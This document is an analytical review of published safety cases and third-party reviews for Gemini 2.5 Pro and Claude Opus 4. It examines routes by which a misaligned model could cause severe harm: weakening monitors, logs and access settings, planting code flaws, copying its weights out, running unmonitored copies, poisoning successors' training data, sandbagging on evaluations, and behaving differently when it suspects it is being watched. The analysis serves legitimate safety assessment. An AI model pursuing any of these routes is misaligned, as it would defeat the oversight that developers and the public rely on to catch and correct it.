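### Deliberate weakening of safeguards

After the brainstorm, the team chose two precursor pathways and two harm-materialisation pathways to work out in detail. One of the precursor pathways starts with a misaligned model using its ordinary work to weaken the systems meant to restrain its successors. Barrett and colleagues worry mainly about circularity here, because a company that uses AI to build and test its safety systems gives the AI a chance to damage them.

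They describe three versions. In one, the model helps write the software that tests models and monitors agents, and leaves gaps in it. This depends on staff trusting AI-written code without checking it enough, and on review practices that assume the author is a human acting in good faith.

In another version, the model changes the settings that control access, logging and the separation between systems. Staff check whether these changes work, but may not consider whether they would help an attacker. Google's cloud has too many settings for anyone to check every change for that risk.

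In the remaining version, a model that prepares training data or helps to set safety limits for robots could bias the data or limits slightly towards risk. In a laboratory, this would look like ordinary variation between experiments. The bias becomes dangerous if the company later uses the same settings in robots that work around people, and nobody has independently tested the physical limits.

None of the three versions causes immediate harm. The company later tests and monitors a more capable model with worse tools, and that model does something the original safeguards would have stopped. The reviewers estimate that this could take months or years.

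The reviewers think the model probably needs situational awareness, because it has to know which systems to target. In the software and infrastructure versions, it must also be able to write plausible code. They consider stealth helpful but generally unnecessary, because they think AI could introduce flaws faster than people could reliably look for them.

Whether that is right depends on what "stealth" means. The safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) defines stealth to include identifying opportunities where oversight is low. A model that deliberately works where nobody is checking has some stealth by this definition, even if it doesn't try to hide what it does there.

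Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of all three versions as low to moderate, but rising as AI does more of the work. They think weaknesses in safety software would be moderately hard to detect. They expect the other two to be harder to detect, because a gap in the logs leaves no record of itself and several stages separate a robot's accident from the data that caused it.

### Over-reliance on AI

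Safeguards can also weaken even if the model is not misaligned. A team starts by giving an AI agent easy jobs, such as writing documentation or small tests. The agent does them well, so people give it harder work, including tasks that senior engineers used to do, and check its output less closely. Eventually it writes most of the new software. AI research could follow the same course if staff first hand over routine experiments and later the search for new training methods.

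Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a functional loss of control. To control a system, people must understand its state and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. If they no longer understand the code, they may not notice a problem, even though the agent would stop if told to. Safeguards designed for the old code may also not fit the new code.

The only ability this strictly requires is agency, meaning that the model can carry out tasks by itself, and developers are trying to build that ability. Any team that gives AI a growing role could be affected, but the reviewers are most concerned about model testing, security tools, training systems and the systems that serve customers, because an undetected mistake there can do the most damage.

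The reviewers call this route highly plausible where robust oversight is missing, the strongest rating in their review. They say such drift is well documented even in industries with decades of safety experience, but they don't discuss any cases. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar process, in which exceptions pile up and review fails to keep pace with the work. The two papers share an author, Fillingham, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

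The rating is also easy to misread. It seems quite likely that people will understand less of what their AI systems do, but severe harm requires a further step, such as a later model exploiting that weakness or a serious error that nobody is left to catch. The reviewers say that the severity depends on the team and on what the model does there, but they don't rate this further step separately. To quantify this route, an analyst would need one probability for the loss of understanding and another for the harm that follows it.

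### Direct action by a misaligned model

In the harm-materialisation pathway closest to Google DeepMind's own concerns, a misaligned model intentionally causes severe harm. The model might start from a test environment with too many permissions, a company server with internet access and weak monitoring, or computers outside the company if it has copied itself there. Earlier damage to the safeguards would make success more likely but is not necessary.

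Broadly, the model learns about its surroundings through its normal work, takes a series of actions that each look harmless but together give it access it shouldn't have, and reaches the systems that control how the company deploys AI. From there it could cause harm in several ways, which Barrett and colleagues rate separately.

| Outcome | Plausibility | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the safeguards on AI systems already in use | Medium to high | Models can already write code and use tools |
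| Cyberattack on critical national infrastructure | Medium | The model would need internet access or a copy of itself outside the company |
| Disruption of Google's services | Medium | There are many systems to attack |
| Attack on the financial system | Medium | AI adds a new mechanism to a risk that others already monitor |
| Manipulation of important communications | Low to medium | The model would have to be in a particular position |
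| Help with making a biological weapon | Low | It would need coordination with people outside |

Every version requires the ability to write and modify code. Situational awareness and stealth also matter, but the reviewers argue that the model may need less of each than the safety case assumes. It can learn where it is from prompts and stored notes, and a monitor that judges each action separately may miss their combined effect. Only the most extreme outcomes also require the model to pursue a complicated goal over a long period or work with outsiders.

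The systems involved therefore include most of the system model: the agent software, the prompts, the memory, the gateway to tools and the monitors. The reviewers identify the monitors as a possible single point of failure. They think the company could recover reasonably well if it noticed early that its safeguards had been switched off, but would have very little chance of undoing an attack on a power grid.

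Part of the evidence for these ratings is weak. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage as a sign that serious disruption of Google's services is feasible. The outage shows how much damage a bad update can do once it reaches millions of machines, but not whether a misaligned model could get into a position to send one. Availability bias also leads people to overuse vivid examples like this one.

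### Harm that begins with an employee's mistake

In the last of the four routes, an employee unintentionally creates the conditions for harm. They might give an agent more access than it needs, turn off the step where it asks for permission, or set up a test environment that is connected to real systems. They might also misunderstand what the agent can reach or what the monitors cover. If something goes wrong, people may respond late because they are unsure whether it is a real incident or who has the authority to stop the agent.

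Barrett and colleagues develop three scenarios. In the first, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent establishes itself on systems outside the company. The closest real case is the attack on Hugging Face later in 2026, which also began during a test. The second scenario is the coding assistant that causes a cloud outage. In the third, a security engineer who urgently needs to fix a software flaw gives an AI tool broad access. The tool's fix passes the tests but contains a new weakness, which outside attackers find after the company releases the fix to users.

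| Scenario | Necessary abilities | Helpful abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Badly isolated test | Cybersecurity skill; planning over many steps | Situational awareness; stealth; persuasion |
| Coding assistant | Writing and modifying code | Persuasion; situational awareness; stealth |
| Tool for finding software flaws | Cybersecurity skill; writing and modifying code | Persuasion; stealth; situational awareness |

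The reviewers rate all three as moderately plausible if the company has no additional layers of defence. They argue that a safety analysis should treat human error as normal. Pressure to work fast makes errors more likely, as does the difficulty of overseeing agents that act faster than anyone can review.

The test scenario does not fit well under human error. The researcher's mistake leaves a way out, but the agent still has to take credentials and set itself up elsewhere, which nobody asked it to do. It would do this only if it had an unintended aim, or if its task was so badly worded that this seemed like a way to complete it. The coding assistant is a much clearer example because the agent only does the job it was given, slightly wrong.

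### The outage, component by component

The system model lets us follow the outage through the company and see what each safeguard contributes. The sequence of events comes from Barrett and colleagues, but some of the detail below is our inference about how the components would probably behave.

The route starts when an engineer asks the agent to change a service and gives it access to systems close to the ones customers use. The access rules permit this. Tighter rules would have ended the route here, before the model acted.

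The agent software then gives the model the task and whatever files and instructions seem relevant. These may not include how much traffic the service gets on a busy day or which businesses depend on it. The model writes code that works, but it also changes a setting in a way that suits only light traffic.

The tool gateway carries out the edit because the agent has permission to make it. Automated checks run the code and find no errors. Most such checks are better at detecting broken code than at predicting how a whole service will behave under load, so the edit could still cause problems under load despite passing.

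The human reviewer sees a sensible summary and a set of passed checks, and approves the change. To catch the problem, they would have had to know what the setting should be, or at least realise they should ask.

A safety monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour finds nothing, because the agent hasn't hidden anything, tried to reach a forbidden system or ignored an instruction. The logs record exactly what the agent did, but nobody has a reason to read them yet.

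When traffic later rises and the service fails, the only component left is incident response. Engineers will probably suspect and undo the change if it was made ten minutes earlier, but if it was made three weeks earlier, with hundreds of others since, finding it could take hours. Most of the damage may depend on how long that takes.

An ability is necessary if the sequence fails without it. If the model has no stealth and its summary openly mentions the new setting, the reviewer may still approve the change, because an honest summary may not reveal that the setting is bad. If the model has no situational awareness, it can still edit the file, and may choose worse settings because it doesn't realise that hospitals rely on the service. If it can't persuade anyone, the reviewer may still approve the change because it passed the checks. The sequence fails only if the model can't write or modify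 code, because then there is no change to approve.

This also means the risk doesn't simply grow with the model's abilities. A better model should choose better settings, but if staff respond by giving it more access and checking its work less, that benefit could disappear. A test of the model alone would not show this.

### What the ratings can support

The ratings are the weakest part of the review. Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of one route as low to moderate, another as high and another as moderate. For direct action by a misaligned model, they rate overall *criticality* as medium to high and rate plausibility only for the separate outcomes. They don't define these terms, give them a probability range or time period, or report how much the team members disagreed. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose would have made the ratings much easier to check.

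The ratings also depend on different conditions. The reviewers rated over-reliance as highly plausible without robust oversight, and an employee's mistake as moderately plausible without extra layers of defence. They did not know how good Google DeepMind's oversight was or how many layers of defence the company had. For the two routes that need a misaligned model, they don't say whether the rating includes the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro is misaligned. Their reasons mostly concern access, complexity and how the company uses AI, which suggests that they assumed misalignment. That would match the safety case's own wording, but a reader who missed this assumption could mistake "medium" for the actual chance of an attack.

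The reviewers rate a cyberattack on national infrastructure higher than the quiet weakening of safety software. This seems odd, because the attack requires the model to get out of the company or reach the internet, whereas the model could weaken the software as part of its normal job. The ratings would make sense if "low to moderate" covered both the weakening and the later disaster, but the review is unclear on this.

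None of this matters much for finding an exception to a developer's rule, because the outage is believable without any rating. But I would not use these ratings to decide which route a company should close first, since it matters a great deal for that decision.

### What the team had to infer

The reviewers had no list of the teams that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, its permissions or its monitors. When discussing scope, they write only that they "infer that the model may be used by GDM employees". In the part on weakened safeguards, they state more confidently that models are already generating and reviewing safety-critical code at Google DeepMind, and use this as a reason for their rating. This may well be true, but they give no source.

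Their system model has the same limitation. It would fit almost any company that runs coding agents, which makes it a useful starting point for other reviewers but also means it cannot show that a particular route is open at Google. To show that, someone would have to replace the general components with Google's actual access rules, monitors and night-time on-call staff.

Barrett and colleagues also mention several risks that they didn't develop into full routes. One is that many copies of the same model might each have narrow permissions suited to their task, but together could have access to almost the whole network and might be able to communicate. Existing oversight assumes a lone human insider and may not suit this situation. Another risk is that a model may develop unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning, when developers train it by rewarding successful actions. The safety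 case does not specify whether its claim covers the training period.

Some facts in the appendix are wrong or out of date. It attributes the RAISE Act to New York City, but the act is a state law. It lists Google as having about 185,000 employees, whereas Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) puts the parent company's total at 190,820 at the end of 2025. These differences don't affect the analysis.

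A mistake about revenue is more serious. The reviewers correctly describe Google as a company with $400 billion in revenue in one place, but elsewhere they give that figure for Google's cloud platform. Alphabet reports total revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025, of which Google Cloud brought in $58.7 billion, so the appendix credits the cloud business with nearly seven times its actual revenue.

This could mislead readers about whether the outage would be severe. Revenue of $400 billion a year is about $1.1 billion a day, so losing one day's revenue would exceed the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google Cloud's actual revenue is about $161 million a day. Even if Google lost all of that for a day, the outage would be severe only if others lost about $840 million more, roughly five times Google's loss. That is possible, given what the CrowdStrike failure cost in the UK alone, but the reviewers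 don't estimate those losses. Their best-developed scenario may or may not meet their own definition of severe harm, depending on how long the outage lasts and which customers it affects.

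## Comparing the reviewers' routes with Google DeepMind's claims

The reviewers' four routes were meant to test an argument that Phuong and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in May 2025. Its main claim, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

Two further claims support this. The first is that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence for the second claim is the model's results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

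The approach is attractive because nobody can yet show directly that a model has the aims its developer intended, and this argument is supposed to work even if the model doesn't have them. The reviewers call the claim clear and the tests thoughtful, and they praise the company for making the tests public and listing several objections to its own case.

The safety case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for only four months, so it had expired under its own terms well before the review came out in April 2026. Google announced a much newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, and the old scores are weak evidence about it. The form of the argument still matters because Google DeepMind's current safety rules use part of it.

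### Where the two requirements come from

Phuong and colleagues base the stealth requirement on a comparison with human staff. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for. A model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do the same.

Google DeepMind's argument assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and that agents are similar enough to people for the comparison to hold. The company's diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

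Phuong and colleagues raise doubts about comparing AI agents with employees. An agent may act too fast for people to keep up, have more opportunities than an employee to do damage, or write code that its reviewers can't follow. Economic pressure may also lead a company to oversee AI less closely than it oversees people.

The company supports the situational awareness requirement by appealing to expert consensus and citing two works, both of which Barrett and colleagues checked. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but doesn't establish how much. A 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues also treats situational awareness as important for deception, but it discusses other failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

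Both requirements are therefore fairly plausible for scheming, but the evidence for extending them to all severe harm is thin.

The safety case names three threat models. In code sabotage, a misaligned model plants flaws in software; in research sabotage, it corrupts research; and in decision sabotage, it steers the decisions people make with its help. The harm is indirect and comes later, much as it does in the reviewers' precursor pathways. The reviewers consider the threat models a useful start, but note that the company did not rate their severity or argue that the list was complete.

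### Matching the routes and finding the gaps

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers compare their own routes with the developer's and assess what the differences mean. The paper doesn't include a route-by-route comparison, but its appendix contains enough information to make one.

The comparison starts by matching each route to a threat model with similar causes and damage. Deliberate weakening of safeguards matches code sabotage when the model works on monitoring software or access settings, and research sabotage when it biases the data used to train robots. Direct action by a misaligned model matches only partly. Phuong and colleagues mention cyberattacks and self-proliferation (a model copying itself to other computers) as examples of severe harm, but their three threat models describe slower, less direct damage. Over-reliance on AI and an employee's mistake have no match because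 neither involves sabotage.

A matched route can still contradict the developer's argument, so the reviewer has to check the required abilities for all four.

| Reviewers' route | Closest threat model | Is stealth necessary? | Is situational awareness necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate weakening of safeguards | Code sabotage; research sabotage | Generally not, though it helps | Probably |
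| Over-reliance on AI | None | No | No |
| Direct action by a misaligned model | Partial match only | Yes, but the model may need less than the company assumes | Yes, but the model may need less than the company assumes |
| Harm that begins with an employee's mistake | None | No, though it helps | No, though it helps |

Over-reliance and employee mistakes contradict the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, if the claim covers every kind of harm. Both routes would still be open even if Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all sixteen tests.

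Deliberate weakening of safeguards is more awkward for the company because it begins with a misaligned model and closely resembles the company's own threat models. The safety case treats a model as safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. If this route doesn't require stealth, the five stealth tests provide no reassurance about it, and the safety case against it depends entirely on the tests of situational awareness. The company could reply that choosing to work where nobody is checking counts as some stealth under its own definition, but it would still have to explain why that takes *top human-level* stealth.

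Direct action by a misaligned model mainly challenges the premise that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary abilities. The surrounding system can partly supply those abilities, so a model that fails the tests by itself might succeed as part of an agent. The reviewers overstate this point slightly when they write that the company requires top human-level situational awareness. It requires only basic awareness, so the surrounding system can do less to reduce what the model itself needs.

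The reviewer can then ask the developer to provide more evidence or narrow its claim. For example, adding "by scheming" to the main claim would exclude over-reliance and honest mistakes. This is legitimate, but executives shouldn't treat the narrower safety case as enough reason to deploy the model.

Narrowing does not help with direct action, which is scheming by any definition. For that route, a reviewer should ask for tests of the complete agent, including its tools and memory. For deliberate weakening, the reviewer should also ask how often staff catch flaws that testers have planted in AI-written changes.

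Reviewers should check that a limit on the main claim also appears in the claims that support it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adapts the argument to a Gemini 2.5 coding agent that works on the code of a company called Robot-Corp. One claim is that unacceptable harm "via scheming" requires both abilities, but a claim below it is that *any* unacceptable harm by a misaligned AI requires situational awareness. The paper lists an obvious defeater, which is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. Adding "via scheming" to the lower claim would answer much of that objection.

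After Google DeepMind clarified its main claim, the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional. The company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was misaligned or scheming, so its claim depends heavily on how well ordinary oversight works.

### Two accidents and a fraud

Google DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues challenge this claim by citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures.

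CrowdStrike's staff had legitimate access to a system for sending updates, and the company's ordinary checks did not stop a faulty update. The case exceeds the reviewers' threshold for severe harm based on a UK loss estimate from the risk-modelling firm Kovrr, not a count of actual losses. Still, the worldwide cost would have to be less than half of that estimate for the case to fall below the threshold. Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million is too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition.

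Both failures were accidental. The CrowdStrike failure therefore refutes the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but not the narrower claim that severe harm *through scheming* requires great stealth. The reviewers think these cases also weaken the narrower claim. They do, slightly, because a deliberately harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake might get past the same checks. But companies make huge numbers of changes, and these two are famous because they went so badly, whereas a saboteur would have to find such a change on purpose.

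The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, but only in one line. They group it with the other two as a case of accepted changes or failed oversight that did not involve top human-level covert behaviour. It deserves more attention because the trader involved, Jérôme Kerviel, acted deliberately. He took positions without authorisation and hid them with fictitious trades. In January 2008 the bank announced that it had lost €4.9 billion (about $7 billion at the time) closing those positions.

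This case is much closer to what Phuong and colleagues have in mind, since an insider covertly did something his employer had forbidden and caused a loss well above the threshold. They could reply that they made an exception for the most skilled people, and Kerviel did know the controls well because he had previously worked in the departments that process and check trades. But the bank's inquiry found dozens of alerts that staff had failed to follow up properly, which suggests poor oversight helped him at least as much as exceptional skill did.

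The disagreement partly depends on how Google DeepMind measures top human-level stealth. If anyone who avoids detection counts as having that level of stealth, no case could disprove the claim that it is required. The company would need to define the ability separately from success, for example by how well a person performs against a specified set of controls.

Rare cases are also consistent with the company's more modest point. Banks employ many traders, and very few lose billions in secret. But oversight that works well most of the time may still be inadequate for an agent that runs in thousands of copies.

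### How much rigour the case needs

The criticality of a safety case describes how much rigour it needs. Google DeepMind did not rate the criticality of its own case, so Barrett and colleagues rated it using severity, exposure and controllability. They took these criteria from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

Engineers who use the standard grade one hazardous event at a time. Severity describes how badly people could be hurt. Exposure describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability describes how easily the driver or someone else could then avoid the harm. A table converts the three grades into a level from A to D, where D demands the most rigour. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the highest severity grade, which covers life-threatening and fatal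 injuries, the table is:

| Exposure | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

The reviewers do not use these exact grades. They describe severity as high, exposure as substantial and controllability as uncertain, and conclude that criticality is high. An attack on a power grid would clearly belong in the highest severity grade. "Uncertain" controllability could fall in either of the last two columns.

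If internal deployment means use throughout Google, exposure is probably high, which gives C or D. If it means use by Google DeepMind alone, exposure might be only medium, which gives B or C. The reviewers' conclusion therefore fits the wider reading well, but on the narrower reading it depends on how easily the company could control a failure.

The wider reading seems right for Google's newest model. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees already use Argon for specialised coding and research. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, a team of Argon agents analysed and applied changes to how Google's data centres use memory. InfoCom describes the agents' task only as finding opportunities for such changes. The difference matters because people have fewer chances to stop a bad change if an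 agent applies it directly.

The reviewers measure exposure by the billions of people who use Google's products, but the standard measures it by how much of the time a dangerous situation exists. Its top grade starts at about 10% of operating time. A Google DeepMind engineer whose agent edits safety tests all day could reach that threshold as easily as an engineer in Google's cloud business. If so, exposure is high on both readings, and both get C or D.

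The number of people at risk ought to matter, and severity seems the natural place to count it, but the standard's severity scale stops at fatal injuries and doesn't distinguish between one death and a thousand. The scale is good enough for deciding that a safety case needs a lot of rigour, but it can't show how much worse a failure across Google would be than one confined to its AI laboratory.

The standard also covers only physical injury, so a cloud outage that cost billions but hurt nobody would not get a level. If exposure were high, an outage that put hospital patients' lives at risk would get level C, provided engineers could normally undo the change in time. A misaligned model that had quietly damaged its monitors would be harder to control and could reach level D. Grading each route separately would be closer to the standard than the reviewers' single rating for the whole deployment,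 and would help a company decide where to focus its effort.

Engineers normally grade a hazard before they give any credit for safeguards. The rating determines how good the evidence of safety has to be, so they can't use that evidence to lower the rating. The reviewers follow this order when they treat controllability as limited because scheming is covert. Their reasoning is therefore not circular, even though Google DeepMind's whole argument is that its model can't scheme successfully.

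Barrett and colleagues write that a similar rating for a car or an aircraft would prompt demands for formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment. Google DeepMind's published case relies almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers add that this reflects the state of the whole field rather than a fault specific to Google DeepMind.

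### How strongly the tests support the claims

Two of the reviewers examined the test results using confirmation theory, in which a result supports a claim if that result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. They graded the support as strong, moderate, weak, mixed or negative.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
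| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The test results give moderate support to claims about the tests and weak support to claims about what the model could do when deployed. An example with invented numbers shows why the support differs. Suppose a model that lacks the tested skills has a 90% chance of failing, while one that has them has a 20% chance. The ratio of these chances is 4.5, so someone who began with even odds would become about 82% confident that the model lacks those skills. Now suppose a model that could be stealthy in deployment has a 60% chance of failing, because it would rely on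 tools and notes that the test leaves out. The ratio falls to 1.5, and confidence that the model lacks stealth in deployment rises only from 50% to 60%.

Barrett and colleagues did not calculate such ratios for the real tests because they thought that the probabilities would be highly subjective and that many of the results overlap. The reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them think carefully about the evidence, but that the resulting grades were not directly useful.

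Overlap is especially important for situational awareness. In nine of the eleven tests, the model has to realise that it can't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. If a model failed eleven independent tests and each failure had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 86. With three, it would be about 3.4.

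A model could also fail these tests because it gives up too early or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation fairly well. Most of the tests run in a single session, so they don't show what an agent could learn from notes it keeps over several weeks.

The stealth tests are better evidence, and the reviewers give most weight to two of the five. In one, the model must take a forbidden opportunity and cover up what it did. In the other, it must get prohibited content past an active monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, as one would expect of a model without much stealth. A longer strategic test is less informative because a model could fail it through bad planning.

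The remaining two stealth tests concern patterns of oversight and the sabotage of human decisions. The reviewers describe these tests inconsistently, as weak evidence about stealth in one appendix and as weak evidence against the company's claim in another. In the decision test, the models swayed people 35–56% of the time without being detected. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human oversight, though it may reflect persuasion or time pressure more than stealth.

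A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers list the "absence of a proof" that the model wasn't sandbagging as a gap in the safety case. Proof is probably too much to ask for any model, but a developer could reasonably try to draw out hidden abilities, for example by training the model to do well on similar tasks, and report whether its scores rose.

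The reviewers' broader objection is that tests of a model's behaviour can never provide enough assurance by themselves. They write that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The comparison is a bit unfair to Google DeepMind, because its tests are meant to measure what the model can do, not how often it fails. But it explains why the reviewers want other kinds of evidence, such as proof that the company controls updates and independently checks its testing software. Even a perfect test result would reveal little about the next version of the model, or about a test that an earlier model had helped to write.

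### What Google DeepMind has published since

Barrett and colleagues print no reply from Google DeepMind, but later versions of the company's safety rules address some of the same problems.

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, introduces a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can no longer rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

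The new definition of stealth is the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than top human-level stealth. The reviewers had recommended lowering the bar. The review is dated ten days after the new framework. The company could have seen a draft before then, but the dates don't show whether the review influenced the change.

The company promises to periodically assess the remaining risk once a model reaches this level, including the risk from high-risk internal uses. It will consider both what the model can do and how inclined it is to misbehave, and add safeguards if necessary, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This answers part of the criticism that the old safety case took oversight for granted.

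The new level still requires both stealth and situational awareness, so a model with only one of them wouldn't reach it. The framework also keeps a version of the old inference. Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model is below all the capability levels, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. A coding agent could be below every level and still cause the cloud outage. The capability levels don't cover this risk, though the company's other safety practices may.

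Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities they require. This is a form of risk-pathway analysis and a good basis for a threshold. But the framework does not set out those paths step by step, so an outside reviewer can't tell from it whether the company left out an important one.

The framework now partly covers over-reliance on AI, with one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on AI capabilities. But in the reviewers' route, over-reliance begins with documentation and small tests, and people could lose track of important code long before a model replaced a whole team.

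Timing is also a concern for internal use, because the company's rules would allow staff to use a new model before its first full capability assessment is finished. The company conducts that assessment before the model's first *external* deployment, then does lighter checks on later versions to decide whether they need another full assessment.

The evidence about newer models is mixed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that Google reported gains on its tests for AI research and misalignment but judged the model too inconsistent to reach a critical level. Google gave few details.

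Google DeepMind published far more about Argon. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control, with threat models, capability assessments and a section on key assumptions. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes the report's 217 pages but complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

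He also points out that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is in a test, and can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. In one example he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because the hijack would become a famous case of deceptive AI in a research paper. This reason suggests that Argon might have acted differently if it hadn't expected researchers to be watching. Sandbagging is therefore a more serious worry with Argon than with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

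This awareness can also distort results in the opposite direction. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that models that recognised a test sometimes behaved more safely and sometimes less safely. A model might behave less safely because it concludes that the researchers are testing its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. An analyst therefore can't correct for test awareness just by assuming that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use.

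## Reviews with inside access: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's assessments

Barrett and colleagues had to infer which of Google DeepMind's teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro and what the model could reach. METR has had much better information about Anthropic's models, because Anthropic has shown METR unpublished reports and test data and answered its questions. But Anthropic wrote the list of routes to harm, and METR checked the reasons for thinking each one unlikely.

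Anthropic (2025) published its first such list in October 2025, in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, a model it had studied especially closely. The report covers sabotage, which Anthropic defines as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company's safety policy did not yet depend on such a report, but Anthropic wrote it and asked METR to review it as practice for more capable models.

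### The nine pathways

Anthropic estimated how many misaligned actions each pathway would require and how complex the hardest would be. It also rated each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong.

| What the model would do | Actions required | Strongest reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Do deliberately poor work across many safety research tasks | Many, simple | Strong: it seems to lack persistent dangerous aims |
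| Sabotage a few important safety experiments or systems | Few, complex | Moderate: aims; monitoring |
| Leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate: aims; monitoring; ordinary security |
| Corrupt the training data of its successors | Some, moderately complex | Strong: aims |
| Leak Anthropic's internal documents or code | Few, simple | Moderate: aims |
| Copy model weights to an outside server and keep running there | Few, complex | Strong: staff would probably notice |
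| Run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own computers | Some, complex | Moderate: aims; limited ability |
| Sabotage research at another large AI developer | Varied | Moderate: limited use there; aims; monitoring |
| Slant the information that reaches government decision-makers | Many, moderately complex | Strong: aims; limited use by governments |

All nine events resemble precursor pathways, because each creates conditions for a later catastrophe without being one itself. Anthropic expects nearly all sabotage risk to pass through one of these events or a similar one that the same safeguards would address. Seven of the nine would take place inside Anthropic, where its models get powerful access earliest.

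The definition of sabotage leaves out two of the four routes that Barrett and colleagues developed, because it covers only misaligned actions. This excludes an honest error that causes a cloud outage and a team slowly losing its understanding of its own code. Anthropic does touch on over-reliance by saying that its report would stop applying if AI did nearly all the work in a critical safety or security function and no human expert regularly checked that work closely enough to spot serious problems.

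### How the argument reaches "very low"

Anthropic makes three general claims about Opus 4. The model is unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. And it is unlikely to have dangerous aims that stay consistent across conversations.

If a pathway requires complex actions, the reassurance comes mostly from the limits on the model's ability. A model that often makes mistakes would probably be detected, and a handful of clear detections could lead Anthropic to withdraw it or monitor it much more closely. A pathway with many separate actions would require the model to have persistent aims, because it would have to make the same harmful choice repeatedly in unrelated conversations.

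Anthropic's analysis of deliberately poor safety research shows how the general claims combine with facts about a particular pathway. Any model can write buggy code or spend too long on an experiment, so limited ability gives little reassurance. Anthropic relies mainly on the model's apparent lack of persistent aims, and also on its staff still taking part in all critical research. It estimates that selective poor work would probably at most triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. Monitoring provides little assurance, because a model could do a simple task badly without writing down its reasons.

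The evidence on escape to an outside server is more mixed. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its data centres and requires two people to control access to the weights. In its tests, Opus 4 never tried to copy itself out on its own initiative, even when an attempt looked likely to succeed. But when testers simulated a copy already running outside with new instructions, the model was very likely to pursue whatever goals it was given. The tests are therefore much more reassuring about whether the model would try to escape than about what it would do afterwards.

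The argument applies least well to leaks, since a single simple action could do the damage. Anthropic tested Opus 4 in 11 scenarios where the model found documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It ran each scenario ten times, and the model leaked nothing. If all 110 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate in such scenarios would be about 2.7%. Repeated runs of one scenario are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic considers leaks the pathway most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

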